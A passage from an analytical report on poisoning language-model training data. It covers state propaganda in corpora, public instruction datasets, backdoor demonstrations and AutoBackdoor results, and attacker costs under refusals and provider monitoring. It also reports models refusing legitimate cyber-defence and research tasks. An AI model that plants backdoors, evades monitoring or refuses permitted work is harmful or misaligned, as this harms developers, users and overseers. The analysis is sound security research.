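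Graf and colleagues' rewriting test comes closest to this setting. The planted claim survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but it survived as a question with an answer in only 34.3%. A tool that extracts question-answer pairs might miss the rest. Both rates depend on the rewriting model's instructions, which here asked for Wikipedia-style prose. A model told to write questions and answers might preserve that format or even create it.

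Poison that reached an instruction dataset could have more effect than the same text in pretraining. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, clean instruction tuning came last and weakened the planted preference. Poisoned instruction data would act at that later stage, and in a much smaller dataset. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how likely planted text is to enter instruction data, so the probability could be much higher or much lower than 0.13%.

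### Propaganda and live search

Propagandists have published far more text than an experimenter would. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). This practice is called "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. Copying text costs even less than generating it, so using an oracle model to generate text would have saved this operation very little money.

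Text on these sites can influence a chatbot by entering its training data or by turning up when the chatbot searches the web to answer a question. Text found through search bypasses the training filters, and a single page can be enough if the search finds nothing better, though its influence may end once the page is gone. Most published tests use finished chatbots, many of which search the web, so their results are weak evidence of what entered the training data.

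An early test by NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, caused much of the alarm about planted web text. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of responses. NewsGuard described the target as the data that chatbots retrieve, although Meduza's headline refers to training data.

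In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, sent from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by UTS (2025), 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Most of those references came in reply to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to such gaps, which they call data voids, rather than to successful grooming of the models.

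The much higher figure in Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) also comes from the choice of questions, which were deliberately about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. NPR and NewsGuard tested false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and found that chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

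The largest of these tests, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covered 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. Being an established outlet in the right language seems to have mattered far more here than publishing millions of copied articles.

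### Propaganda in training data

Evidence about training has to come from the corpora themselves or from models that answer without searching. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found a significant amount of the network's material in Common Crawl. The researchers caution that this does not prove the material reached a training set, since developers filter and deduplicate crawl data. They also looked for traces of it in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, by having the model continue passages of text. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published its 3.6 million articles of 2024.

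Some developers now exclude such material by domain. The team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual European model, removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Filtering by domain doesn't remove copies or references on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, and ISD's *Link by link* found hundreds of other web pages that cite it. A link doesn't include the article's text, but an editor who cites an article may repeat its claims.

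The clearest case of state messaging in training data comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

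Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Most were copies on other sites, so a blocklist of government and news domains would have missed them. The state also did not have to place each copy itself. Researchers who plant comments one at a time don't measure this spread.

Waight and colleagues also tested the effect of training by giving Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, further pretraining on Chinese documents and then standard instruction training in English. With 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web pages pushed the answers in the same direction, but less strongly.

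This shows that state media can change a model through training alone, though an attacker could not rely on 6,400 articles being enough. The model had seen little Chinese and was trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, with no competing text mixed in. The same articles scattered through a full corpus might have much less effect.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Several completed distinctive phrases from the state-coordinated articles 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that the articles were in their training data. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern with GPT-5.5. Either propaganda or a lack of critical writing in those languages could produce this pattern. Waight and colleagues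 believe that any influence so far has been unintentional, since these governments were writing for human readers.

Propaganda's share of a corpus can also rise when other publishers block crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state-owned and state-influenced media in FineWeb. In English, outlets whose editorial content is controlled by a government supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest sharp rise began in late 2024, as editorially independent outlets blocked crawlers and the number of their pages fell several-fold. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) also warns that uneven blocking may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

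State media of both kinds still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so most English text on a subject will come from elsewhere. Smaller languages have less competing text. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and that controlled outlets produced more than half of the state media pages in each language. Graf and colleagues expect planting text to be easier in such languages for the same reason.

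## Case reports and threat models for public instruction datasets

Some instruction data comes directly from outsiders, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for a crawler, as they would after planting text on the web. Furukawa and Oprea describe two ways the public contributes. People can submit finished examples, which lets them control both the instruction and the response, or chat with a model the developer hosts, which lets them control only the instruction.

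### Who can contribute and who checks

Public repositories have the lowest barrier to entry. Anyone with a free account can publish a dataset on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models and datasets. Its documentation describes automatic scans for malware, unsafe code in a common file format, and passwords uploaded by mistake. A dataset of fluent but misleading answers would contain none of these and would pass every scan, so whoever downloads it has to judge whether the answers are sound.

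Volunteer projects add human reviewers. In OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation, while others rated the messages and flagged spam. This kind of review catches nonsense and abuse, but a clean-label poison looks like a good contribution. A reviewer who sees one message at a time is also unlikely to notice that the same contributor keeps recommending the same product.

Other datasets reuse material from community websites. LIMA, a carefully selected set of 1,000 examples, includes questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users vote on each other's answers. LIMA uses only high-scoring answers from these sites, so an attacker would have had to write something that other users liked. That is harder than getting past a spam filter, but a helpful answer can still contain a planted recommendation.

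Paid contractors wrote the school math problems in GSM8K. Its creators had other workers solve each problem again, and fixed or dropped those with conflicting answers. This check works well for questions with a single correct answer, but not for advice or opinions. An attacker would also have to get hired, which usually means giving a name and payment details. Companies that buy finished datasets may know much less about who wrote them, and Sun and colleagues count outside vendors among the unverified sources of fine-tuning data.

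Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was trained on conversations that people posted through ShareGPT, a tool for sharing chats with ChatGPT. Furukawa and Oprea classify this as direct submission, because a person who submits a transcript could have written the model's replies too.

The operator of a hosted chatbot records each conversation and knows that the responses came from the model. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of conversations, came from such services. Furukawa and Oprea adapted their data-extraction attack to this setting by having the hosted model write both the questions and the answers. The contributions look like ordinary use, and the operator pays to generate nearly all of the text. This suits their attack because each planted example is harmless by itself. An attacker who wanted to plant dangerous medical advice would first have to get the hosted model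 to write it.

Examples also move between datasets. Tülu 3, for instance, draws on both WildChat and OpenAssistant. Merging can remove poison, since people who combine datasets often keep only part of each. But if a project later deletes a bad example, copies remain in other datasets, whose users may not know which contributor the example came from.

### What the threat models assume

Warnings about poisoned datasets often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that an attacker could upload one, that someone would train on it, and that this has already happened.

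An attacker could almost certainly upload a poisoned dataset, because public repositories are open by design. Security teams already plan for this. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. They work on Microsoft's security research and AI red teams, which look for weaknesses before attackers do.

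It is less certain that a stranger would train on the upload. Sun and colleagues assume in their benchmark that developers download unverified datasets from public repositories and fine-tune on them. This is reasonable, since even Amazon's team built its training mixture from public datasets. But developers are much more likely to choose an established dataset with many users than a new one from an unknown account. An attacker would have to make the new dataset attractive, perhaps by including a lot of useful clean data, or get examples into one that developers already trust. Being able to generate poison cheaply with a language model doesn't make either task much easier, although the model could also write the useful clean data.

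The attacker in these experiments has fairly modest powers. In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can add instruction-response pairs but cannot change the model's parameters, the training method or the order of the data. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker knows what the dataset is for but not which model the developer will train on it, so it tests the attack on a smaller public model.

The type of task also limits the attacker. Sun and colleagues planted their words in poems and stories because an out-of-place word in a multiple-choice answer or a mathematical solution would be obvious to filters and readers. This attacker could not plant words unnoticed in a dataset made up entirely of multiple-choice and mathematical tasks.

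UK AISI, a British government institute, announced Souly and colleagues' experiments in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which suggests that attacks "may be easier than previously believed". The small number of documents the backdoors needed supports this claim but doesn't show that fine-tuning data is easy to reach, which Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied less.

The claim that such an attack has already happened has the weakest support. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep sells security software and was arguing that the risk deserves more attention, so it had good reason to mention any case it knew of. The statement covers only widely used models, so it doesn't rule out that someone has poisoned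 an obscure dataset or a company's private model.

### Malware on public hubs

The reported attacks through public hubs involve malware. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and a repository of agent skills (add-ons that teach AI agents particular tasks). The entries stole passwords and other credentials, gave outsiders hidden access to computers, or hijacked agents to mine cryptocurrency.

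In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports that a later scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, or about one in 650,000. GGUF is a common file format for running models on one's own computer. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. These are the "victims" in the title, but a download does not prove that anyone ran the malware, and some may have come from automated tools.

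In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files. They later changed the template that formats each conversation so the model would show users a command that unpacked the program. The attack did not depend on the model's training, so someone could have attached the same program to a clean model.

These cases do show that people with criminal aims upload files to AI repositories and that strangers download some of them. An attack on a dataset could also involve a delay like the one between planting the malware and activating it. A developer might check a dataset carefully, then download a later version that its owner has poisoned. Recording the exact version that passed the check and training only on it would prevent this.

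The number of malware cases is a poor estimate of how often people poison instruction data, because poisoned examples are harder to detect. Software can search millions of model files for a hidden program, which doesn't belong there, but a poisoned example is ordinary text in a file full of ordinary text. The same hub could contain more poisoned datasets than infected models even if every report were about a model.

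### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A developer who trained on poisoned data might never notice, especially if they checked only general ability. Across Sun and colleagues' 12 models, the planted word appeared in an average of 0.47% of responses to unrelated tasks. On three standard tests, the poisoned models' scores differed from the original models' by an average of one percentage point.

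If users did complain, the developer would still have to trace the behaviour to a few examples in the training data. Models recommend odd products and write insecure code for many reasons other than poisoning. A company that found the cause might prefer to retrain the model and say nothing.

If each successful attack independently had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, the chance of no public reports would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten successful attacks and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, after 100. At that discovery rate, a lack of reports would be strong evidence against 100 successful attacks but very weak evidence against ten.

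The discovery rate is unknown and probably varies with the type of attack. Crude poison that made a popular model insult its users would soon attract attention, but a slight preference for one company's products could go unnoticed for years. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against frequent, obvious attacks than against rare, subtle ones.

### Altering a model for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). She posted about the experiment on X, and news outlets in several languages covered it. Priyadarshini's Digital Trends article, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026), gives the same cost and time.

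The fullest news account of Paxton-Fear's tests is Antipov's (2026) Russian article *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"). Paxton-Fear first ran a harmless test, using extra training to change the model's coding style. The model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when told to go back to the old one. She then trained it on ten examples of code with a security flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. Afterwards the model regularly produced code with this flaw, including for new requests and in subject areas that the examples had not covered.

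She also found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones, which fits the general trend in Bowen and colleagues' experiments. Antipov reports that the flaw appeared "regularly", which is not an attack success rate, so the result is hard to compare with other experiments that used ten examples.

Antipov describes an earlier model by David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, that stole data when it worked on drug development. It sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes planting a backdoor in five open-weight models with different designs, using the same small add-on method. The models behaved normally outside the intended context. These demonstrations make it unlikely that Paxton-Fear's result depended on a peculiarity of one model.

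The $100 is the price of altering a copy of a model, which is a different task from getting a stranger to train on planted data. Paxton-Fear controlled the whole training run, so she could choose the learning rate, leave out clean data that might weaken the behaviour, and check the result before stopping. An attacker who contributes to someone else's dataset controls none of this and may never learn whether the poison worked, but the developer pays for the training.

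Cheap writing made little difference to the price, since ten short pieces of flawed code are a few hours' work for a competent programmer.

An attacker who alters a model still has to get people to use it. Semgrep warns that someone could host a malicious version of an open model and that no method reliably detects the change. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the personal security blog flyingpenguin, points out that an altered model is a new file with a different cryptographic hash. People who specify the original release will not receive the altered one. Digital signatures and control over account names can help them tell the two apart.

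This objection is right about existing users, but someone looking for a new model could still pick the wrong one. The five infected models in Düzgün's scan averaged nearly 500 downloads. That is far fewer than a leading open model gets, though it might be enough for an attacker who wants access to a few valuable computers. To reach a larger audience with the altered model, an attacker would need a good reputation, a convincing imitation of a known publisher or a stolen account, and the $100 covers none of these.

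The demonstrations and experiments therefore leave different parts of an attack untested:

| Work | What the attacker controls | Who trains the model | What the attacker would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Instructions and responses in a small part of a dataset | The developer | Get a developer to use the dataset |
| Furukawa and Oprea, direct submission | Instructions and responses in their own contributions | The developer | Get the examples past the project's checks |
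| Furukawa and Oprea, hosted chatbot | Instructions only | The developer | Have the conversations selected for training |
| Paxton-Fear | All of the extra training | The attacker | Get people to use the altered model |

### Opponents of AI who spoil training data

Some people want to poison training data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement that aims to feed misleading or corrupted material to future models until they become less useful. The article also warns of a huge risk of collateral damage, because people who had no part in the dispute would get worse answers too, including those who ask chatbots medical or legal questions.

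The movement is good evidence of motive, and it changes the usual cost estimates. Musser's model of propaganda starts from an hourly wage, but protesters work for free and don't need to profit from the result. Some don't need secrecy either. Publicity attracts more volunteers, although developers can also learn from it which sites and tools to block.

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl and showed that some of this material gets into training data, but not that it made any model worse. To show harm, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the text, using amounts close to those that reach a corpus.

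The protesters have also chosen a difficult goal. If general damage depends on the poison's share of the training text, as Halder and colleagues' results suggest, they would have to publish more as corpora grew. A language model could write the text cheaply, but the protesters would still need crawlers to collect it.

A protester who wanted to plant one specific behaviour might need far less text. The fine-tuning experiments produced such behaviours with tens or hundreds of examples, few enough for one person to contribute to a volunteer project. That person would have to write plausible answers and avoid attention, whereas much of the current movement relies on publicity and large amounts of junk.

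## Whether refusals by commercial models raise the attacker's costs

Developers train most commercial language models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may refuse an attacker who asks for poisoned examples. Each refusal wastes a request and some time, because the attacker must then reword the request, write the example by hand or try another model. Repeated attempts also give the provider more evidence, and it can close the account. If refusals were common, machine-written poison would cost more than the price of its tokens.

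A model can only assess the request it receives. A request for party ideas that mention a burger chain looks like ordinary advertising, and the harm comes later, when someone plants the answer in a dataset. An attacker whose requests are refused can also switch to an open-weight model and run it privately. That model may refuse some requests too, but no provider sees the attempts or can cut off access.

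Which argument is stronger depends largely on what the poison contains.

### Poison that looks harmless

Commercial models wrote the poison in several published experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote AutoPoison's brand mentions and refusals for Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the poems and stories for Sun and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote technical documents for Hu and colleagues. In the main text of *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues don't mention that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused any requests or that they had special access to it. The other two teams don't mention refusals or special access when they explain how they generated their poison.

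This is only weak evidence that the models never refused. Researchers seldom report a refusal that they got around by rewording the request, and a few refusals among thousands of requests would probably not be worth mentioning. Hu and colleagues all worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or belonged to its fellows programme. They may have had access that outsiders lack, although they don't mention any.

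Still, most of these requests gave the models little reason to refuse. Many ordinary customers want text that names a product or a poem that includes a certain animal. In AutoPoison's over-refusal attack, the attacker wanted refusals, so an oracle model that refused readily would have made the work easier.

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes a trigger, writes the poisoned examples, and then checks and revises them for up to three rounds. The instructions openly described the aim as covert, which gave the model more reason to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 of the resulting examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones, three open-weight models recommended a chosen brand in 82% to 93% of tests with the trigger.

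In the run for which the team published costs, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, wrote and checked the examples. It used 20,000 to 22,000 tokens to produce 100 examples, at a cost of about 1.5 cents. At 200 to 220 tokens per example, the total is too small to include many long failed attempts. It could include several short refusals, though the main text mentions none. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might respond differently to the same instructions.

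The *AutoBackdoor* experiments also covered medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias. With 100 or 200 poisoned examples, these attacks succeeded in 86.5% to 98.7% of tests. Such text falls between harmless and openly dangerous. A false medical claim can read like any other health article, and a model may write it without recognising the problem, or treat it as fiction or a teaching example. Alber and colleagues also used a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to write false articles about vaccines.

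### Openly harmful answers

To teach a model to comply with dangerous requests, an attacker needs examples of dangerous answers, which a safety-trained model should refuse to write. For their experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues used answers from models whose safeguards had been bypassed, so refusals were enough of an obstacle to require a workaround, at least for this kind of content. Refusals could not have affected the same team's gibberish backdoor, which needed no language model to write it.

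*Pick Your Poison* (2026) shows that a model may help with one half of a harmful example, the question. The paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand a set of 324 harmful questions from a public test set to about 1,500. Four new questions for each original would have made 1,620 in total, so most of the requests must have worked, although the rounded figure could hide some refusals.

The model wrote only questions in this case. A model could reasonably write dangerous questions but refuse to answer them, because a correct answer might give a reader a new ability and a question usually doesn't. An attacker who wants to train a model to comply with harmful requests would still need the answers.

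### Refusal rates on other kinds of request

No published study appears to have measured how often commercial models refuse to write poisoned training examples. Researchers have measured refusals on many other requests, but those rates vary too much to serve as an estimate.

The models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused 59.7% to 98.4% of requests in openly harmful sets. They refused at most 2.8% of an older set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and 15.2% to 45.2% of a newer, more difficult harmless set. Refusal rates for poison requests could fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how suspicious the requests look.

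A refusal can also happen at three points. The provider's classifier may stop a request before or during the answer, the model may decline in writing, or another filter may block the finished answer. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model declined a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the refusals. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids the provider's filters and faces only the refusals that come from the model's training.

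Rates also differ greatly between commercial models. The study *RefusalBench* (2026) compared models on requests about biological research, presented in a standard form and four alternative framings:

| Model | Access | Refusals, standard form | Range across all five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commercial only | 97.2% | 94.4% to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial only | 80.6% | 80.6% to 87.2% |
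| Amazon Nova Pro | Commercial only | 0.6% | 0% to 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 0.6% | 0% to 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0% | 0% to 31.1% |

In the standard form, Amazon's model refused almost no requests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost all of them. Switching between commercial models can therefore matter as much as switching to an open-weight one. But the absolute refusal rates for biology requests are a poor guide to those for other topics. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of even the biology requests that the researchers classed as benign, and it would surely not refuse that many requests for product recommendations.

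Refusals also obstruct people with legitimate aims. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words associated with attacks and 11.2% for equivalent requests without such words. An open-source model refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for a model whose developer emphasised safety. If models react this strongly to vocabulary, they will tend to miss poison written as pleasant advice in everyday words.

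Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) come closest to this subject in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They simulated research tasks inside an AI company, some of which involved writing synthetic data to train another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused when the purpose was to change a model's values or make it less inclined to preserve itself. They refused much less often for ordinary purposes, such as improving the model's mathematics. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less overall.

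The purpose of the research mattered more than the type of work, so a request to write training data was not suspicious in itself. Sonnet 4.5 also once refused to help the researchers format descriptions of their test scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. None of these tasks involved poison, and the researchers noticed the refusals while looking for sabotage. But the results suggest that the same request for training data could succeed or fail depending on how clear its purpose is to the model.

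### Whether an open-weight model is good enough

Shu and colleagues repeated the brand experiment using Llama-2-chat-13B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, to write the poison instead of the commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on a dataset with a poisoning rate of 5%. The effect was comparable, so an attacker without access to the commercial model could have planted this behaviour about as well.

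The comparison doesn't measure how much refusals raise an attacker's costs, however, because both oracles had safety training and a request to mention a brand was unlikely to trigger a refusal from either. Researchers could instead send the same openly harmful requests to two equally capable models, only one of them trained to refuse, and record the failed requests and the extra hours of work. Shu and colleagues' test shows that a smaller open-weight model was capable enough to produce poison for one planted behaviour, at one poisoning rate, in one small target model.

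The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. That put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to do as well. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score of 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

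The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the date and the test. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An undated forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train on private tests, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to the difference a user would notice. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

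Even a ten-month lag would rarely matter to someone writing poison. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match Kimi's score, so earlier closed models scored lower, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the poison in the experiments described above. The index measures general ability, not skill at writing convincing examples, but any recent model can easily add a brand to an answer or a year to a poem.

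Frontier models might help more with specialised medical or software text, where a small mistake could reveal the poison. The test with Llama-2-chat-13B provides no evidence about such material. The strongest open-weight models are also too large for an ordinary computer, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts like any other provider. An attacker who needed both a model of that strength and privacy would have to pay for powerful hardware, though a much smaller model could produce simple text.

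### Monitoring as a separate cost

A provider can detect misuse and ban an account even if its model never refuses a request. Musser treats these as separate costs in the model of propaganda introduced earlier. As before, *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the posts written per hour, *a* the speed-up from reviewing, *c* the computing cost of a draft and *u* the usable share. Monitoring adds *λ*, the chance that the provider detects misuse in any one draft, and *P*, the cost of resuming work after each detection. The expected cost of a usable post is then:

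(*w*/(*aL*) + *c* + *Pλ*) / *u*

Refusals lower *u* in the formula. They also raise the cost that monitoring imposes on the attacker, since more attempts give the provider more chances to notice. Musser assumes that each detection would cost between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average, and calls this assumption perhaps generous.

If the propagandist's only alternative to a monitored model is writing everything by hand, good monitoring can be expensive for them. A detection rate below about 0.1% per draft has little effect. If 75% of the model's drafts are usable, the detection rate would have to reach about 4% (95% interval 0.9% to 12%) before writing by hand became cheaper. For a campaign of ten million posts, monitoring could raise costs by up to about $3.5 million, depending on how good the model is.

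An open-weight alternative puts a much lower ceiling on that cost. If *u*₁ is the usable share for the commercial model and *u*₂ the share for the open-weight one, the commercial model stays cheaper only while:

*Pλ* < (*w*/(*aL*) + *c*) × (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/*u*₂

The right-hand side is what the better model saves on each draft. If the open-weight model is 90% as reliable, the final fraction is about 0.11, so the propagandist would accept monitoring costs of up to only 11% of the cost of producing and reviewing a draft. Musser found that a detection rate of about 0.2% would make the propagandist switch, as long as both models produced usable drafts more than half the time. Monitoring would then add less than $250,000 over the same ten million posts. If the two models were equally reliable, the right-hand side would be zero, and any risk of detection would make the open-weight model cheaper.

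This calculation leaves out the cost of setting up the open-weight model and assumes that people choose the cheapest option. Musser concludes that both refusals and monitoring help mainly when no comparable open-weight model exists or when propagandists are reluctant to change tools. Some propagandists evidently took little care in choosing or checking their tools. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output first. A refusal left in an instruction dataset by mistake would attract less attention, because refusals are normal there, but it would not teach the behaviour the attacker wanted.

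### How well Musser's model fits poisoning

Musser's main results concern millions of posts, whereas many of the poisoning experiments used hundreds of examples or fewer. If each request has the same independent chance *λ* of detection, the chance of at least one detection in *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *λ*)^*n*

If each request has a 0.1% chance of being detected, an attacker has about a 10% chance of being caught at least once in 100 requests and a 99% chance in 5,200, AutoPoison's highest poison count. With Musser's average penalty of an hour and a quarter per detection, the attacker would expect to lose about eight minutes of work in the first case and six and a half hours in the second. Monitoring would add little work for an attacker generating a small batch, even if it reliably caught anyone who generated thousands of examples.

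Refusals could change the result by increasing the number of requests. If a model refused nine requests in ten at random, an attacker would need about 1,000 requests to get 100 examples, and the chance of detection would rise from 10% to 63%. The true increase could be larger, because refused requests are probably more likely to attract the provider's attention. For a small batch, refusals may therefore matter more for the added risk of detection than for the lost time. Real refusals aren't random, however. A model may refuse every request of one kind and none of another, and repeating the first kind would then produce no examples.

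Setup costs also matter more for a small batch. In one of Musser's examples, a propagandist can spend $600 adapting an open-weight model to match a commercial one. If the commercial provider catches 0.1% of drafts, the $600 pays off only after about 130,000 posts (95% interval 38,000 to 420,000). For a batch of 100 examples, the same formula with the average penalty implies that the provider would have to catch about 75% of drafts before the $600 was worth spending.

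On those figures, an attacker who needed little text would stay with the commercial model, contrary to what Musser found for large campaigns. But this result depends on the $600 setup cost. Shu and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-13B without adapting it, and attackers who already run such a model have no setup to pay for. For them, Musser's conclusion holds for small batches too. Even a simple setup might discourage a beginner, and Musser suggests that a refusal or a quick ban could put some people off language models altogether.

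The comparison with propaganda is weakest on the penalty for detection. A propaganda campaign has to continue after each ban, so Musser counts the time it takes to resume. An attacker who has collected 100 examples no longer needs the account, so a ban the following day would not add to the attacker's costs. The provider would have to act before the batch was complete to stop the work.

If someone discovers the poison months later, a provider that kept its logs could search them for the same text and find the account that requested it. For an attacker with a job or a company to lose, that risk could outweigh the rest of the expense, and a penalty of two hours' wages would greatly understate it. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such record with a provider.

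Identity checks increase the penalty because they connect the account to a person and make a banned account harder to replace. Their strictness has varied. Early users of GPT-3 had to join a waiting list and describe their planned use, but OpenAI dropped the list about 18 months after announcing the model. It did the same for its image generator DALL·E 2 after five months. Musser also mentions CAPTCHAs, but expects them to add little to the cost.

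The detection rate is the largest unknown. Musser had no measurements of it and calculated results for a range of values. A provider's count of banned accounts would not reveal the rate, because it leaves out everyone the provider missed. The rate is also likely to differ between kinds of poison, because repeated requests for dangerous answers stand out more than requests for friendly product recommendations, which resemble those of thousands of other customers. Monitoring is therefore most likely to catch the attackers who also meet the most refusals, so they have the strongest reason to use an open-weight model from the start.

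## What tests of defences show about the attacker's costs

Companies that rent out language models can do little about poison generated on a private computer. Developers who collect training data and people who use the finished models have more options. They can raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, remove some of those examples before training, or make the result more likely to be noticed. Most published tests of these defences measure only how often a fixed amount of poison still works.

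### Why small amounts of poison are hard to filter

A filter that catches half of the poison doubles the number of examples an attacker must submit, and one that catches 90% multiplies it by ten. But filters also flag clean examples by mistake, and they make more of these mistakes as the dataset grows, even if the amount of poison stays the same. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples. In a set of 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 90 poisoned examples and nine clean ones. In a set the size of Tülu 3 with the same 100 poisoned examples, it would flag the same 90 and about 9,400 clean ones.

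The developer could delete everything flagged and lose only 1% of the data. But ten poisoned examples would remain, and ten were enough to plant some behaviours in Sun and colleagues' PoisonForge experiments, although in a much smaller dataset. Catching 99 of the 100 would normally mean flagging more clean examples too. If people checked the flagged examples before deletion, they would have to read more than 100 for each poisoned one.

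Wan and colleagues tested a filter on real poison, using 100 falsely labelled examples in a training set of about 5,000. They trained a model briefly and removed the examples whose labels it predicted worst, since false labels are hard to predict. Removing 6.3% of the training set, or about 315 examples, eliminated half of the poison. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the test texts instead of 92.8%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. If the filter worked equally well on a set the size of Tülu 3 with 100 poisoned examples, it would remove 50 of them along with about 50,000 clean examples.

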